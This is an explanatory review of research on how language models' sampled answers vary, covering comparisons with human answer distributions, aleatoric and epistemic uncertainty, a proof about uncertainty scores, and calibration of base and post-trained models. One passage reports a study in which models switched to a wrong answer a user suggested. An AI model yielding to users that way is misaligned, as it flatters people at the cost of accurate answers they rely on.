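Where several people have responded to the same prompt, researchers can test whether a model's samples vary as the people's answers do. Giulianelli, Baan and colleagues (2023), in *What Comes Next?*, did this for four tasks. For each prompt, they compared up to ten human texts (five for dialogue) with ten samples from a model. They measured how much pairs of human texts differed in wording, grammar and meaning, and did the same for pairs of samples.

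| Task | Prompts | Model | Model's variation compared with people's |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German translation | 500 | Opus-MT | Much lower |
| Text simplification | 2,000 | Flan-T5-large | Lower |
| Story writing | 759 | GPT-2 large | Moderately higher |
| Dialogue | 1,028 | DialoGPT-medium | Moderately higher |

In one sentence, ten translators rendered the phrase "reacted cautiously" in six ways, while all ten of the model's samples used *vorsichtig reagiert*. In one dialogue, a speaker says they need to take a business call. The people all replied with a short "sure" or "go ahead", but the model's replies were long and sometimes incoherent, and one was that the speaker needed a friend instead. Much of the model's extra variation in dialogue therefore came from poor answers rather than a fuller range of good ones.

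The measure is limited because two sets of texts can be equally varied but have quite different content. Giulianelli and colleagues found incoherent replies even where the amount of variation matched. Some people also wrote several replies to the same dialogue, which may have led them to vary their replies more than they otherwise would. All four models are small and date from 2022 or earlier, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

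Single-word answers can be compared directly. In *Predict the Next Word*, Ilia and Aziz (2024) used the Provo Corpus, in which about 40 people guessed the next word in each of 2,687 contexts from 55 short English passages. They drew 1,000 samples per context from GPT-2. For subsets of the contexts, they also drew 40 samples per context from each of two larger models, BLOOM and ChatGPT.

When Ilia and Aziz split the human answers to a context into two groups, the average total variation distance between the groups was 0.42. Much of that may be sampling error, since each group had only about 20 answers. The distance from the human answers was 0.64 for GPT-2, 0.61 for BLOOM and 0.76 for ChatGPT. Asking ChatGPT for a list of 40 words in one response, instead of sampling it 40 times, raised its distance to 0.82. Ilia and Aziz had to replace about 60% of GPT-2's distributions with human ones to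 bring its distances down to the human level.

GPT-2 did well where grammar nearly fixed the next word and worst where people's answers varied most. Synonyms do not explain the gap between GPT-2 and people, because the results were similar after Ilia and Aziz grouped words by meaning. Unfamiliar text does not explain it either, since training GPT-2 further on some of the Provo passages left its distance from people's answers at 0.66.

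GPT-2 nonetheless had a lower calibration error than people did. When the most common human answer counted as correct, the error was 0.20 for GPT-2 and 0.60 for the human answers. The human error was high because of this scoring method. The most common word made up only about 0.40 of human answers on average, so people seemed underconfident about an answer that was correct by definition.

These models are also old. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and BLOOM and ChatGPT from 2022. In *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, Jacobs and Grobol (2026) tested Pythia models of different sizes on 3,085 sentence openings with at least 100 human answers each. Larger models matched people more closely, up to the largest tested, which had 2.8 billion parameters. But the best-fitting model still assigned a probability of only about 0.25 to words that 75%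 of people gave.

Part of this gap may come from the task. A model that continues "After a cup of" has to allow for "hot", as in "hot tea". In Smith and Levy's web text, "hot" made up 3% of continuations, but no student wrote it. Even after Jacobs and Grobol rescaled the model's probabilities to cover only words that people had given, most were still too low.

The human figures are also imprecise. Nair and Oh (2026) note in *Clozing the Gap* that cloze studies usually collect fewer than 100 answers per context and only one from each person, so they miss words that readers consider possible but do not write down. GPT-2's probabilities predicted reading times better than cloze answers did on four of six measures. A model's probabilities can therefore differ from cloze counts and still indicate what readers expect.

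### Training on several answers to the same prompt

Ilia and Aziz suspected that models match people poorly because models are rarely trained on several continuations of the same context. Groot, Lacunes and Ilia (2025), in *Learning to vary*, tested this by training two models further on Provo passages with all the human answers, and measuring how far the models' answers were from people's on passages held back from training. The models were GPT-2 and Mistral-7B-Instruct, a post-trained model with about 7 billion parameters. For comparison, the researchers also trained some copies on only the original passages and others on only the most common human answer.

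| Further training | GPT-2 | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.607 | 0.812 |
| Original passages | 0.612 | 0.805 |
| Most common human answer | 0.556 | 0.563 |
| All human answers | 0.550 | 0.499 |
| Distance between two groups of people | 0.443 | 0.443 |

Training on all the answers closed about 85% of the gap between Mistral and the human level. Training on ordinary text from the same source made almost no difference, so the results support the explanation for Mistral. For GPT-2, training on all the answers closed about 35% of the gap, and 16 answers per context worked nearly as well as the full set. Most of GPT-2's gain came from training on the most common answer alone, so including people's differing answers added little.

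The training also made Mistral worse at questions with one right answer. Groot and colleagues wrote 55 factual prompts, such as one about the first country to invade Poland in the Second World War, and counted how often 40 samples gave the expected word. Mistral's rate fell from 0.59 to 0.13. Most of that loss may be unrelated to varied answers, because training on the original passages also cut the rate, to 0.23. The rest of the loss is consistent with the model having learned to vary its answers even when only one is right.

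Studies of newer models also find too little variation in most settings. In *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026), 100 people asked for a word associated with a cue gave an average of 38.4 different responses. A hundred samples at temperature 1 contained 14.5 different responses from a Mistral model, 6.8 from a Llama model and 1.4 from a Qwen model. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) compared 67 linguistic features across five kinds of English and found that models generally varied less than people in all but spoken conversation, where they varied more, as DialoGPT had done. Post-training accounts for some of the loss of variation in assistants.

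### Is disagreement between people the world's uncertainty?

Giulianelli and colleagues treat variation among human texts as aleatoric, or irreducible, uncertainty. That is reasonable for stories, because no further information would reveal the one right story to write, but less clearly so for judgements. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) found that much of the disagreement in a set of human labels came from stable tendencies of individual annotators. Someone who knew which annotator was answering could predict the label better, so the spread is irreducible only for an observer who lacks that information.

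The overall distribution of people's answers also doesn't show whether people disagree with each other or are each undecided. The split is 50–50 if half of a population always answers yes and half always answers no, and also if everyone picks yes or no with equal probability. A model whose samples split 50–50 matches both populations, but only in the second might a person answer differently when asked again.

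On questions of fact, people also differ because some of them are wrong. Suppose English speakers guess whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means "head" or "tail" and split evenly. A model that copies them has a KL divergence of 0 from the human distribution and 0.69 from the dictionary's, which puts all probability on "head". The model's even split reflects people's ignorance, and anyone who took it for the world's uncertainty would wrongly conclude that the word has no settled meaning.

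In practice, models' answers show less ignorance than people's. In *KnowledgeGain* (2026), a study of what readers learn from science news, people answered 35.2% of questions correctly and 40.7% incorrectly, and said they did not know the rest. A model that answered directly was right 91.6% of the time and never answered "don't know". Asking it to play a range of people lowered its accuracy only to 90.2%. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) found the same with a question about compound interest. Some people mistakenly applied simple interest, but simulated respondents described only by their demographics almost always gave the correct answer, €2,420.

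More capable models can match people's answers less closely. In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026), real pupils answered 69% of questions correctly, while the most capable models playing pupils approached 98%. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) reports that base models reproduce many typical human mistakes, but usually less often than people make them. Their training text includes Wikipedia and books, which contain far more correct answers than an average person could give from memory.

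Mistakes remain in the distribution even when the most common answer is good. *Transcendence* (2024) describes models trained to predict the moves of chess players up to a certain skill level. Different players make different mistakes, so choosing the most probable move works like a majority vote and can beat any one of those players. Sampling moves in proportion to their probabilities brings the mistakes back. The variation between samples then partly reflects how often people blunder, and is little evidence of whether a position has several equally good moves.

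Researchers would have to remove the errors from human answers before using them to measure the world's uncertainty. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) finds that most studies instead treat all disagreement as noise or all of it as genuine. *VariErr NLI* (2024) tries to separate errors from genuine disagreement in judgements of whether one sentence follows from another. Four annotators labelled 500 items and explained their choices, producing 1,933 pairs of label and explanation. The same four people then judged whether each explanation made sense for its label, without seeing who had written it. If an annotator rejects their own earlier explanation, the label was probably a mistake, whereas two conflicting labels that both pass this check are evidence of a real difference in interpretation. The method is hard to apply widely because the second round took 7,732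 judgements for 500 items, and most collections of human answers, including the Provo Corpus, have no explanations to judge.

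## The view that one answer distribution cannot separate the two

Researchers disagree about whether the entropy of a model's samples measures aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty. In *Semantic Energy*, Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025) write that semantic entropy "only reflects aleatoric uncertainty", by which they mean randomness in how the model generates text. In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) also call the variation within one model aleatoric. They define epistemic uncertainty as doubt about whether this is the right model to use, and estimate it from how much other models' answers differ.

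In *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) sampled each model's answer to a multiple-choice question up to 100 times and treated the entropy of the answers as epistemic uncertainty, which they describe as "improvable gaps in its inherent capabilities". Models were also more likely to switch to a wrong answer suggested by a user when their samples had varied. On economics questions, seven models switched an average of 37.6% of the time when their samples had varied and 10.1% when they had not. In *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps*, Bakman, Kang and colleagues (2025) think most research on detecting wrong answers aims "to better quantify epistemic uncertainty", though few researchers say so.

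Part of the disagreement is about definitions. If we take the model as given, its next answer is random even to someone who knows the model perfectly, so all variation between samples is aleatoric. But that definition also makes an even split over the meaning of *kichwa* aleatoric, although a dictionary would remove it. If aleatoric uncertainty is defined as the spread of the reference distribution p\*, the right name for the variation depends on the question. "Epistemic" suits Guo and colleagues' exam questions, because each has one correct option. It would also suit most of TriviaQA, on which Ma and colleagues and Hamidieh and colleagues tested their methods, but not a question about the result of a coin toss.

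Ma and colleagues support their label with cases in which a model gives the same wrong answer five times. The entropy is then zero even though the model lacks the fact. In some data sets, nearly half of the unanimous answers were wrong. These cases show that entropy can fail to reveal ignorance, but they don't rule out that ignorance can also cause entropy, as the scattered answers about the protein STARD10 suggest it does.

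Other writers reject labeling the variation as either the world's uncertainty or the model's. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) points out that generation settings also affect how much samples disagree, so the disagreement does not divide cleanly into the two kinds of uncertainty. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, concludes that token probabilities alone cannot separate the two. Tomov and colleagues prove a formal version of this claim.

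### Why no score computed from p can tell them apart

Their Proposition 3.3 concerns a question with K possible answers, to which a model gives some distribution of answers p. The proof compares two situations that could both be true:

1. The reference distribution is identical to p. The gap KL(p\* ‖ p) is then 0.
2. The answer that the model gives least often is the only right one. If that answer has probability p_min, the gap is −ln p_min.

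The K probabilities add up to 1, so the smallest is at most 1/K. The gap in the second situation is therefore at least ln K. But the model's answer distribution p is the same in both situations, so any score calculated from p is the same whether the match is perfect or the gap is ln K or more.

The coin and the Swahili word are examples of these situations with an even split between two answers. The gap is 0 for the coin and ln 2, or 0.69 nats, for the Swahili word.

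The result applies to entropy, the number of distinct answers, the share of the most common answer and anything else computed from p alone. Drawing more samples does not help, because it only gives a more precise estimate of p. The proof does not cover scores that also use the wording of the question or a second model's answers.

The proposition says that both situations are possible, but not that they are equally likely. Someone who already knows how spread out p\* is can learn a good deal from p. If there is one right answer, for instance, high entropy guarantees a gap. If all K answers should be equally common, Tomov and colleagues show that the gap is exactly

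KL(p\* ‖ p) = −ln K − (1/K) Σ ln p(a)

In that case, low entropy signals a problem. The table gives the gap for two sets of samples under three assumptions about the world.

| Model's samples | Entropy | Gap if only A is right | Gap if only B is right | Gap if A and B should be equally common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% A, 50% B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 90% A, 10% B | 0.33 | 0.11 | 2.30 | 0.51 |

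Moving from the top row to the bottom row lowers the entropy. This is an improvement if only A is right, but it widens the gap otherwise. How useful entropy is in practice therefore depends on which of these cases are most common.

### A test with counts from Wikipedia

To find out, Tomov and colleagues needed questions with several right answers and a reference distribution for each. They started from two existing collections, MAQA, which contains questions with a list of right answers, and AmbigQA, which contains search queries that people can interpret in more than one way.

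A language model first rewrote each question to ask for a single answer. "What are the essential components of the fire triangle?" became "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?" For each listed answer, a program then searched about 65 million passages from English Wikipedia for ones that contained both the answer and a keyword from the question. A passage can mention both Apple and Steve Jobs without saying that he founded the company, so a second model, Gemma 3 12B, checked whether each passage supported the answer.

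Tomov and colleagues used each answer's share of the supporting passages as its probability in p\*. For the fire triangle, 32 passages supported fuel, 31 heat and 25 oxygen, which gives 0.36, 0.35 and 0.28. They dropped any question with a listed answer that no passage supported. That left 468 questions in MAQA\*, the new version of MAQA, and 2,553 in AmbigQA\*. The average entropy of p\* was 1.11 nats in MAQA\*, about the same as an even three-way split, and 0.64 in AmbigQA\*.

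They tested the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 14B. The table shows how well each uncertainty score ranked pairs of questions by their gaps, from the worst result to the best, where 0.5 is chance.

| Score | TriviaQA | MAQA\* | AmbigQA\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Probability of the likeliest response | 0.69–0.79 | 0.49–0.56 | 0.56–0.64 |
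| SAR, which gives relevant words more weight | 0.73–0.86 | 0.51–0.62 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Iterative prompting | 0.69–0.90 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.56–0.66 |
| Disagreement among three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |
| Linear probe of internal activations | 0.65–0.75 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Small neural-network probe | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |

Iterative prompting puts a possible answer in the prompt and checks whether the model changes its own answer. It was designed for questions with several answers, but it did little better than semantic entropy here.

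Disagreement among models fell furthest, from ranking first on TriviaQA to chance on MAQA\*. It is open to the same objection as variation within one model. Suppose one model always answers "fuel", another always answers "heat", and the reference distribution p\* is an even split between them. The two models disagree completely, but the average of their answer distributions equals p\*.

The probes are small programs that Tomov and colleagues trained to predict the gap from a model's internal activations just before it answers. They conclude that the activations contain nothing about the gap beyond what p already shows. This conclusion is a little stronger than their results support, since the linear probe beat semantic entropy on MAQA\* for all six models. But the advantage was small, and the probes were trained on measured gaps, while semantic entropy used no training examples.

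All the scores did worse as the entropy of p\* increased. On the questions with the most evenly spread answers, many of them ranked the gaps in the wrong order, indicating more uncertainty for distributions that were closer to p\*. The formula for equally common answers predicts this.

The contrast grew with model size. As Gemma 3 grew from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, semantic entropy's score rose from 0.78 to 0.93 on TriviaQA but fell from 0.69 to 0.52 on MAQA\*. Tomov and colleagues explain that a small model has often learned none of the right answers, so its answers vary widely, and both its entropy and the gap are large. A larger model has learned more of them, so less of the variation in its answers comes from missing knowledge. Leading models are much larger than any in this test, and if the trend continues, their entropy would be a poor guide to the gap on questions like those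 in MAQA\*.

### Is frequency of mention a fair reference?

Proposition 3.3 holds for any reference distribution, but the experiment depends on treating Wikipedia counts as the right one. Tomov and colleagues defend this choice on the grounds that models are more accurate about facts that appear often in text, and that a model's answer probabilities correlate with such counts. They also argue that an ideal model trained on unlimited text would reproduce the frequencies in that text.

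They checked the counts against two other large text collections, RedPajama and the Pile. These gave similar reference distributions, and the score for semantic entropy with the Gemma 12B base model on MAQA\* stayed between 0.53 and 0.55. Allowing for error in the counts lowered the score slightly, to 0.50 in the most cautious version, so noise in the counts does not seem to explain the poor results. *Structurally Separated Uncertainty in Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) has since reused the data and describes the counts as a "model-independent measure of answer ambiguity".

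But even stable counts can be the wrong target. An ideal text predictor would match how often writers give each answer to the question "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?", which may differ from how many Wikipedia passages connect each component with the fire triangle. Tomov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that models approach these counts as their training data grows.

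How often text mentions something can also be a poor guide to what a user needs to know, as with the colour of bananas. The number of passages about metformin is weak evidence of how many people with type 2 diabetes should take it, and weaker evidence of whether a particular patient should.

AmbigQA\* has a separate problem: many AmbigQA queries are ambiguous only because the user left something out, which Tomov and colleagues do not count as aleatoric. They say MAQA is the only dataset they know of that meets their definition. The MAQA results are therefore a better test of their claim than the AmbigQA\* results, and semantic entropy performs worse on MAQA.

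### When any valid answer counts as correct

Many users would accept any component of the fire triangle as an answer. Suppose a model always answers "oxygen". All its answers are right, but its gap is about 2.2 nats if we assign a probability of 0.01, as Tomov and colleagues do, to each answer it never gives. Suppose another model gives the wrong answer "carbon" in 20% of its samples and divides the rest among the three right answers in the same proportions as Wikipedia. Its gap is only −ln 0.8, or about 0.22 nats.

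Anyone ranking these models by their gap would prefer the one that is wrong a fifth of the time. The gap matters to a researcher who wants representative samples, but a user who needs one correct answer has more use for a score that predicts errors. A score can do that fairly well even if it fails to rank the gaps correctly.

Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, tested this on questions that also came from MAQA. They wrote 539 sets of three related questions: one with a single right answer, one that accepts any of several answers, and one that leaves out information needed to answer it. They compared 16 uncertainty scores on five models, including GPT-4.1.

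The prediction–rejection ratio measures how much accuracy improves when a system rejects its most uncertain answers, with 0 for rejecting at random and 1 for a perfect ranking. On this measure, semantic entropy scored 0.589 on the single-answer questions and 0.429 on those with several valid answers. All 16 scores were lower on the second set, and the score for asking the model to state its confidence fell the most, from 0.611 to 0.262.

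So semantic entropy became less useful but stayed well above chance. The two studies drew on the same collection and had three models in common, which suggests that much of the difference in their conclusions comes from what each used the scores to predict. The two declines are not directly comparable because the studies used different measures.

The drop occurs because a model that names all three components of the fire triangle equally often has the same entropy as one guessing among three answers. A system that rejects high-entropy answers will therefore throw out some good ones along with the guesses.

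Leaving out information had the opposite effect. The models almost never asked for clarification, the only response counted as correct. They often chose one interpretation and answered consistently, so their uncertainty scores were lower than for ordinary wrong answers. When Goloburda and colleagues mixed these questions with the single-answer ones, semantic entropy scored 0.444.

An earlier paper, *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*, found that repeated sampling works well on ambiguous questions. Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave AmbigQA questions to PaLM, a 2022 Google model. PaLM could write out an interpretation before answering, and an answer counted as correct if it fitted any of the listed interpretations. The researchers measured confidence as the share of ten samples, drawn at temperature 0.5, that matched the greedy answer.

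On ambiguous questions, this share had an AUROC of 0.821, compared with 0.731 for the probability the model gave to its response. On unambiguous questions, the figures were 0.830 and 0.843. Ambiguity therefore barely affected the usefulness of repetition but made the response's probability much less informative. Part of that decline may be an artefact, since the interpretations made some responses longer and a longer response tends to have a lower probability.

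Repetition was also better calibrated than the response's probability on AmbigQA, with an average error of 0.120 against 0.316. If a system had to get at least 80% of its answers right, it could answer 26.2% of the questions using repetition and 17.4% using the response's probability. The advantage held under a stricter rule that required the answer to fit the interpretation PaLM had written.

These results do not conflict with Proposition 3.3. Cole and colleagues predicted whether an answer was correct and did not try to identify why the answers varied. They also explicitly set aleatoric uncertainty aside and studied uncertainty about what the question means.

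*MAQA* (2024), which introduced the collection, found that moving from single-answer to multi-answer questions hurt uncertainty scores much more on its own questions than on AmbigQA. Its explanation is that a person who asks an ambiguous question usually still wants one answer. For example, "Where does the new Fallout game take place?" has one answer once the game is clear, whereas the fire triangle always has three components. Cole and colleagues' success may therefore not carry over to questions like the one about the fire triangle.

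Even on AmbigQA, newer evidence is less favourable. In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) found that for clear questions, errors became more common as semantic entropy rose, but that this trend was much weaker for ambiguous ones. One ambiguous question, "What is it called when you mix up the letters of a word?", has both "anagram" and "dyslexia" as accepted answers. They did not have the model interpret the question first, which may be one reason their results differ from Cole and colleagues'.

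They also tested whether semantic entropy could identify the ambiguous questions. With Llama 3.1 8B on AmbigQA, its AUROC was 0.54, barely above chance. In earlier work by Cole and colleagues, the best method for recognising ambiguous questions was right 58% of the time, compared with 53% for calling every question ambiguous. In practice, then, the amount of variation is a poor clue to whether a question has more than one answer.

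The standard tests also contain some ambiguous questions. Staliūnaitė and colleagues report that about 16% of TriviaQA questions are ambiguous, although researchers usually treat each question in the dataset as having one right answer.

### Are two kinds of uncertainty enough?

Michael Kirchhof, Gjergji Kasneci and Enkelejda Kasneci doubt that "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are the right categories to separate. Their 2025 paper *Position* argues that the definitions contradict each other even in simple cases. Suppose someone knows that a coin has either two heads or two tails. Epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if it means disagreement between plausible models, but close to its minimum if it means the number of plausible models left.

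Definitions of "aleatoric" also conflict. If a researcher fits a straight line to data that follow a curve, some error will remain however much data they collect. Some definitions count that error as aleatoric because no straight line could remove it, while others don't because a curve could.

Methods that estimate the two kinds of uncertainty separately may also give nearly the same information in both estimates. Kirchhof and his co-authors cite experiments on a wide range of methods in which the two estimates had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999.

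Their main objection concerns assistants that can hold a conversation. Suppose a user asks when the first Harry Potter film came out, and the answer depends on the country. If the assistant has to reply immediately, it has no way to find out which date the user wants, so the uncertainty looks aleatoric. If it can ask which country the user means, it can reduce the same uncertainty, which then looks epistemic. Once it decides to stop asking questions, any remaining uncertainty looks aleatoric again, even though the model has learned nothing new about films.

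For such systems, they recommend studying what users leave out, which follow-up questions are worth asking, and how to tell users about the remaining possibilities. An assistant could list the release dates and explain that they depend on the country, which is more useful than a confidence of 50%. They accept that numbers are better when the output goes to another program, such as one that abstains below a threshold. They would also keep the two terms for some purposes, such as deciding which training data to collect, as long as authors define them.

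Proposition 3.3 still holds under this criticism because it requires only a stated reference distribution, whatever the two parts of the uncertainty are called. But the criticism does affect which reference distribution to use. Before the user names a country, p\* covers several release dates, and afterwards it puts all its probability on one. A model whose samples perfectly matched p\* at the start of the conversation would have a gap if it kept giving the same mixture of dates after the user named a country.

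The right response also depends on more than whether the uncertainty is reducible. Goloburda and colleagues chose their three types of question because each calls for a different action. A system that lacks a fact should look it up or abstain, one that has several valid answers can give any of them, and one given an unclear question should ask the user what they mean. If an assistant's samples split evenly between two dates, any of these actions could be right, and the split alone does not determine which.

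## Are sampled answer frequencies calibrated?

Suppose a model answers ten questions a hundred times each, and its most common answer to each question appears in 70 samples. If the share of samples is a calibrated measure of confidence, the most common answer should be right on about seven of the ten questions. The model is overconfident by 20 percentage points if that answer is right on only five questions, and underconfident by 30 if it is right on all ten.

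Ten questions are too few to tell. Even a perfectly calibrated model would get exactly seven right only about 27% of the time, and it would get five or fewer right about 15% of the time. Researchers therefore use hundreds or thousands of questions, sort them into bins by confidence, and summarise the result as the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (questions in bin / all questions) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

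If half the questions have a confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.8, and the other half have 0.5 for both, the error is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05.

Drawing only a few samples per question also makes a model look more confident than it is. A model that splits evenly between two answers should have a confidence of 0.5, but one answer usually comes out ahead by chance. The leading answer's share averages 0.62 with ten samples and 0.56 with fifty.

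A good AUROC does not imply good calibration, because AUROC depends only on how a score ranks answers. Adding 0.2 to every confidence would spoil the calibration without changing the ranking. A perfectly calibrated score can also be useless for picking out wrong answers. In an example from *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026), a model is right 70% of the time and always has a confidence of 0.7, so it is perfectly calibrated but has the same confidence in its right and wrong answers.

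### Why training on text might produce calibration

Nobody trains a base model to make its answer shares match its accuracy. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, proposed a reason why the two might match anyway. Suppose that whenever a model's top answer has a share of 70%, it is right only 60% of the time. A simple rule would then lower the model's loss. On those questions, multiply the probability of every wording of the top answer by 0.64, and rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The top answer's share falls from 0.7 to 0.6, and the other answers' combined share rises from 0.3 to 0.4. The average loss per question changes by

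0.6 ln(0.7/0.6) + 0.4 ln(0.3/0.4) ≈ 0.092 − 0.115 = −0.023

Applying the rule takes no knowledge of the right answers, only of the model's own confidence. If training has already made every improvement as easy as this one, the model must be calibrated. The argument combines three claims with different degrees of support:

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| A model is calibrated exactly when no rule of this kind lowers its loss | Proved |
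| Training a base model leaves no easily learned improvement unmade | Assumed, with an earlier proof of a weaker version |
| The rule is easy to learn if the model can anticipate its own answers | Conjectured, with a proof that a small addition to the model could apply the rule |

The need to anticipate answers arises because a model writes one token at a time. Suppose 70% of a model's samples name Canberra as the capital of Australia and the rest name Sydney. To apply the rule, the model has to change the probability of its first token. A response that opens with "Canberra" will give the top answer and one that opens with "Sydney" will not, but one that opens with "The" could go either way. If g is the chance that a response will end up giving the top answer after a particular token, the rule multiplies that token's probability by

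1 − g + 0.64g

before rescaling. This is 0.64 for "Canberra" and 1 for "Sydney". If 70% of the responses that open with "The" go on to name Canberra, it is 0.75 for "The". Rescaling divides all three by 0.75, so "Canberra" becomes less likely, "Sydney" becomes more likely and "The" stays as it was.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit could make this adjustment if it had the value of g at every point in the response. Their proof does not show that training would find the adjustment.

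The theory predicts that base models will be calibrated when they answer directly. It gives no reason to expect calibration after reinforcement learning or preference learning, which use other losses, or when a model works through a problem first, because the model usually cannot predict the result before doing the work. The theory also assumes that the questions resemble the training text. That assumption would fail on a test of common misconceptions, where the most common answer in the training text may be wrong.

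### Tests of base models and assistants

To test these predictions, Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used school mathematics problems (GSM8K), harder mathematics problems (OpenMathInstruct-2), trivia questions (TriviaQA) and factual questions chosen to be difficult for GPT-4 (SimpleQA). Each prompt began with five worked examples in one of three styles: a word or short phrase, a full sentence, or written reasoning followed by an answer. The researchers drew 50 samples per question at temperature 1, grouped them by meaning, and compared the largest group's share of the samples with how often its answer was correct.

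| | Direct answer | Reasoning first (mathematics only) |
|---|---|---|
| Base models | Well calibrated in nearly every test | Underconfident |
| Post-trained models | Often overconfident | Underconfident on school problems, overconfident on harder ones |

Base models with a billion parameters or fewer were about as well calibrated as the largest. More accurate models weren't visibly better calibrated either, so a weak model can often be wrong and still have answer shares that match its accuracy. Answering in a sentence instead of a word also made little difference, which fits the idea that calibration depends on whether the model can anticipate the meaning of its answer.

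A comparison of three versions of Mistral 7B helps to separate the effects of different kinds of post-training. The first was the base model, the second was trained further to imitate chosen answers, and the third had that same training followed by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the answers that raters prefer. Imitation uses the same loss as base training, and the second version stayed fairly well calibrated. The DPO version was much worse calibrated. The theory predicts this, although results from one family of models cannot establish that every form of preference learning has the same effect.

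The researchers also tested the idea of anticipation directly. They used LoRA to train a small set of extra weights for each of five Qwen2.5 base models. The target was the model's own distribution of final answers, right or wrong, given only the question. When the original answers followed written reasoning, the trained model had to produce the final answer without writing the reasoning. Five models and three answer styles gave 15 cases on GSM8K.

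The original model was well calibrated where the extra weights reproduced the answer distribution closely, and poorly calibrated where they did not. Most of the poorly calibrated cases involved reasoning, so some other effect of reasoning could explain much of the pattern. The exception, the smallest model answering in full sentences, is better evidence for the theory because it had trouble with both anticipation and calibration without doing any written reasoning.

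Models can also learn to predict their own performance. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained models to predict from a question alone what fraction of their samples would be right. The predictions worked well on the kind of question used in training but were poorly calibrated on new kinds. *CALIBER* (2026) trains a model to estimate its chance of success both before and after it reasons. Both methods add special training, so neither shows that a base model makes such estimates when it answers normally.

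Results on multiple-choice questions also suggest that post-training is a cause of miscalibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared the base and post-trained versions of six models. It used the probability of each option letter directly, which repeated sampling at temperature 1 would estimate. Given the same plain prompt, the average calibration error was 0.06 for the base models and 0.19 for the post-trained versions. Putting the question in the chat format that assistants normally use raised the post-trained models' error to 0.22.

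### Some assistants are calibrated and others are not

An earlier result from OpenAI shows that post-training does not always ruin calibration. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions that each have one indisputable answer. The researchers asked four OpenAI models each question 100 times at temperature 1, then compared how often the most common answer appeared with how often it was correct. For all four models, more frequent answers were more accurate. For o1-preview, a post-trained model that reasons before it answers, accuracy roughly equaled frequency.

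This is consistent with the theory of Nakkiran and colleagues, which predicts calibration under certain conditions but does not rule it out under others. Reasoning may also change the answer to a factual question less often than the answer to a mathematics problem. If o1-preview either recalled a name or did not, its first guess and its final answer would often agree.

The counting method could also have made o1-preview look better calibrated than it was. Wei and colleagues grouped answers by matching strings instead of meanings, so the same answer in different words could count as separate answers. This can lower the share of the most common answer and hide overconfidence. The same models were clearly overconfident when asked to state a percentage, so the result applies to the frequency of their answers and not to the confidence they state.

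Newer measurements on harder questions are less encouraging. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyses 265,000 samples that 53 participants in a graduate course collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, with 50 samples per question at temperature 1. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent and slightly more accurate on the same questions. Its calibration error was 0.30, compared with 0.41 for GPT-4.1.

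The participants wrote their own prompts and did not record the exact model versions. Ding repeated part of the comparison on 48 questions, with a fixed prompt and fixed model versions. GPT-4.1's answers again agreed with each other more than the mini model's did, but this time the two models were equally accurate. A smaller check on Anthropic's models, with ten samples per question, found a similar pattern. Claude Opus 4.7's answers reached 80% agreement on 88% of questions, and it was wrong on 36% of those. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on 20% of the questions where its answers reached that level.

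Part of the agreement reflected an option's position more than its content. When Ding shuffled the options, GPT-4.1 mini's most common answer kept the same content in every order on only 35% of questions, and GPT-4.1's did on 56%. Both models tended to avoid option D whatever it contained. Repeating an unchanged prompt cannot reveal this because the options stay in the same order.

These studies cover few of the leading models of late 2026, and developers have published few calibration results themselves. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results.

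### How reasoning changes calibration

Scattered mistakes explain the underconfidence that Nakkiran and colleagues found in base models that reason first. Suppose a model solves each mathematics problem in a test correctly in 60% of its attempts, and its mistakes on each problem are scattered over many different numbers. The most common answer is then always right but has a share of only 60%, so the model is underconfident by 40 percentage points. On the school problems, the most common answer was almost always right but had only a small lead.

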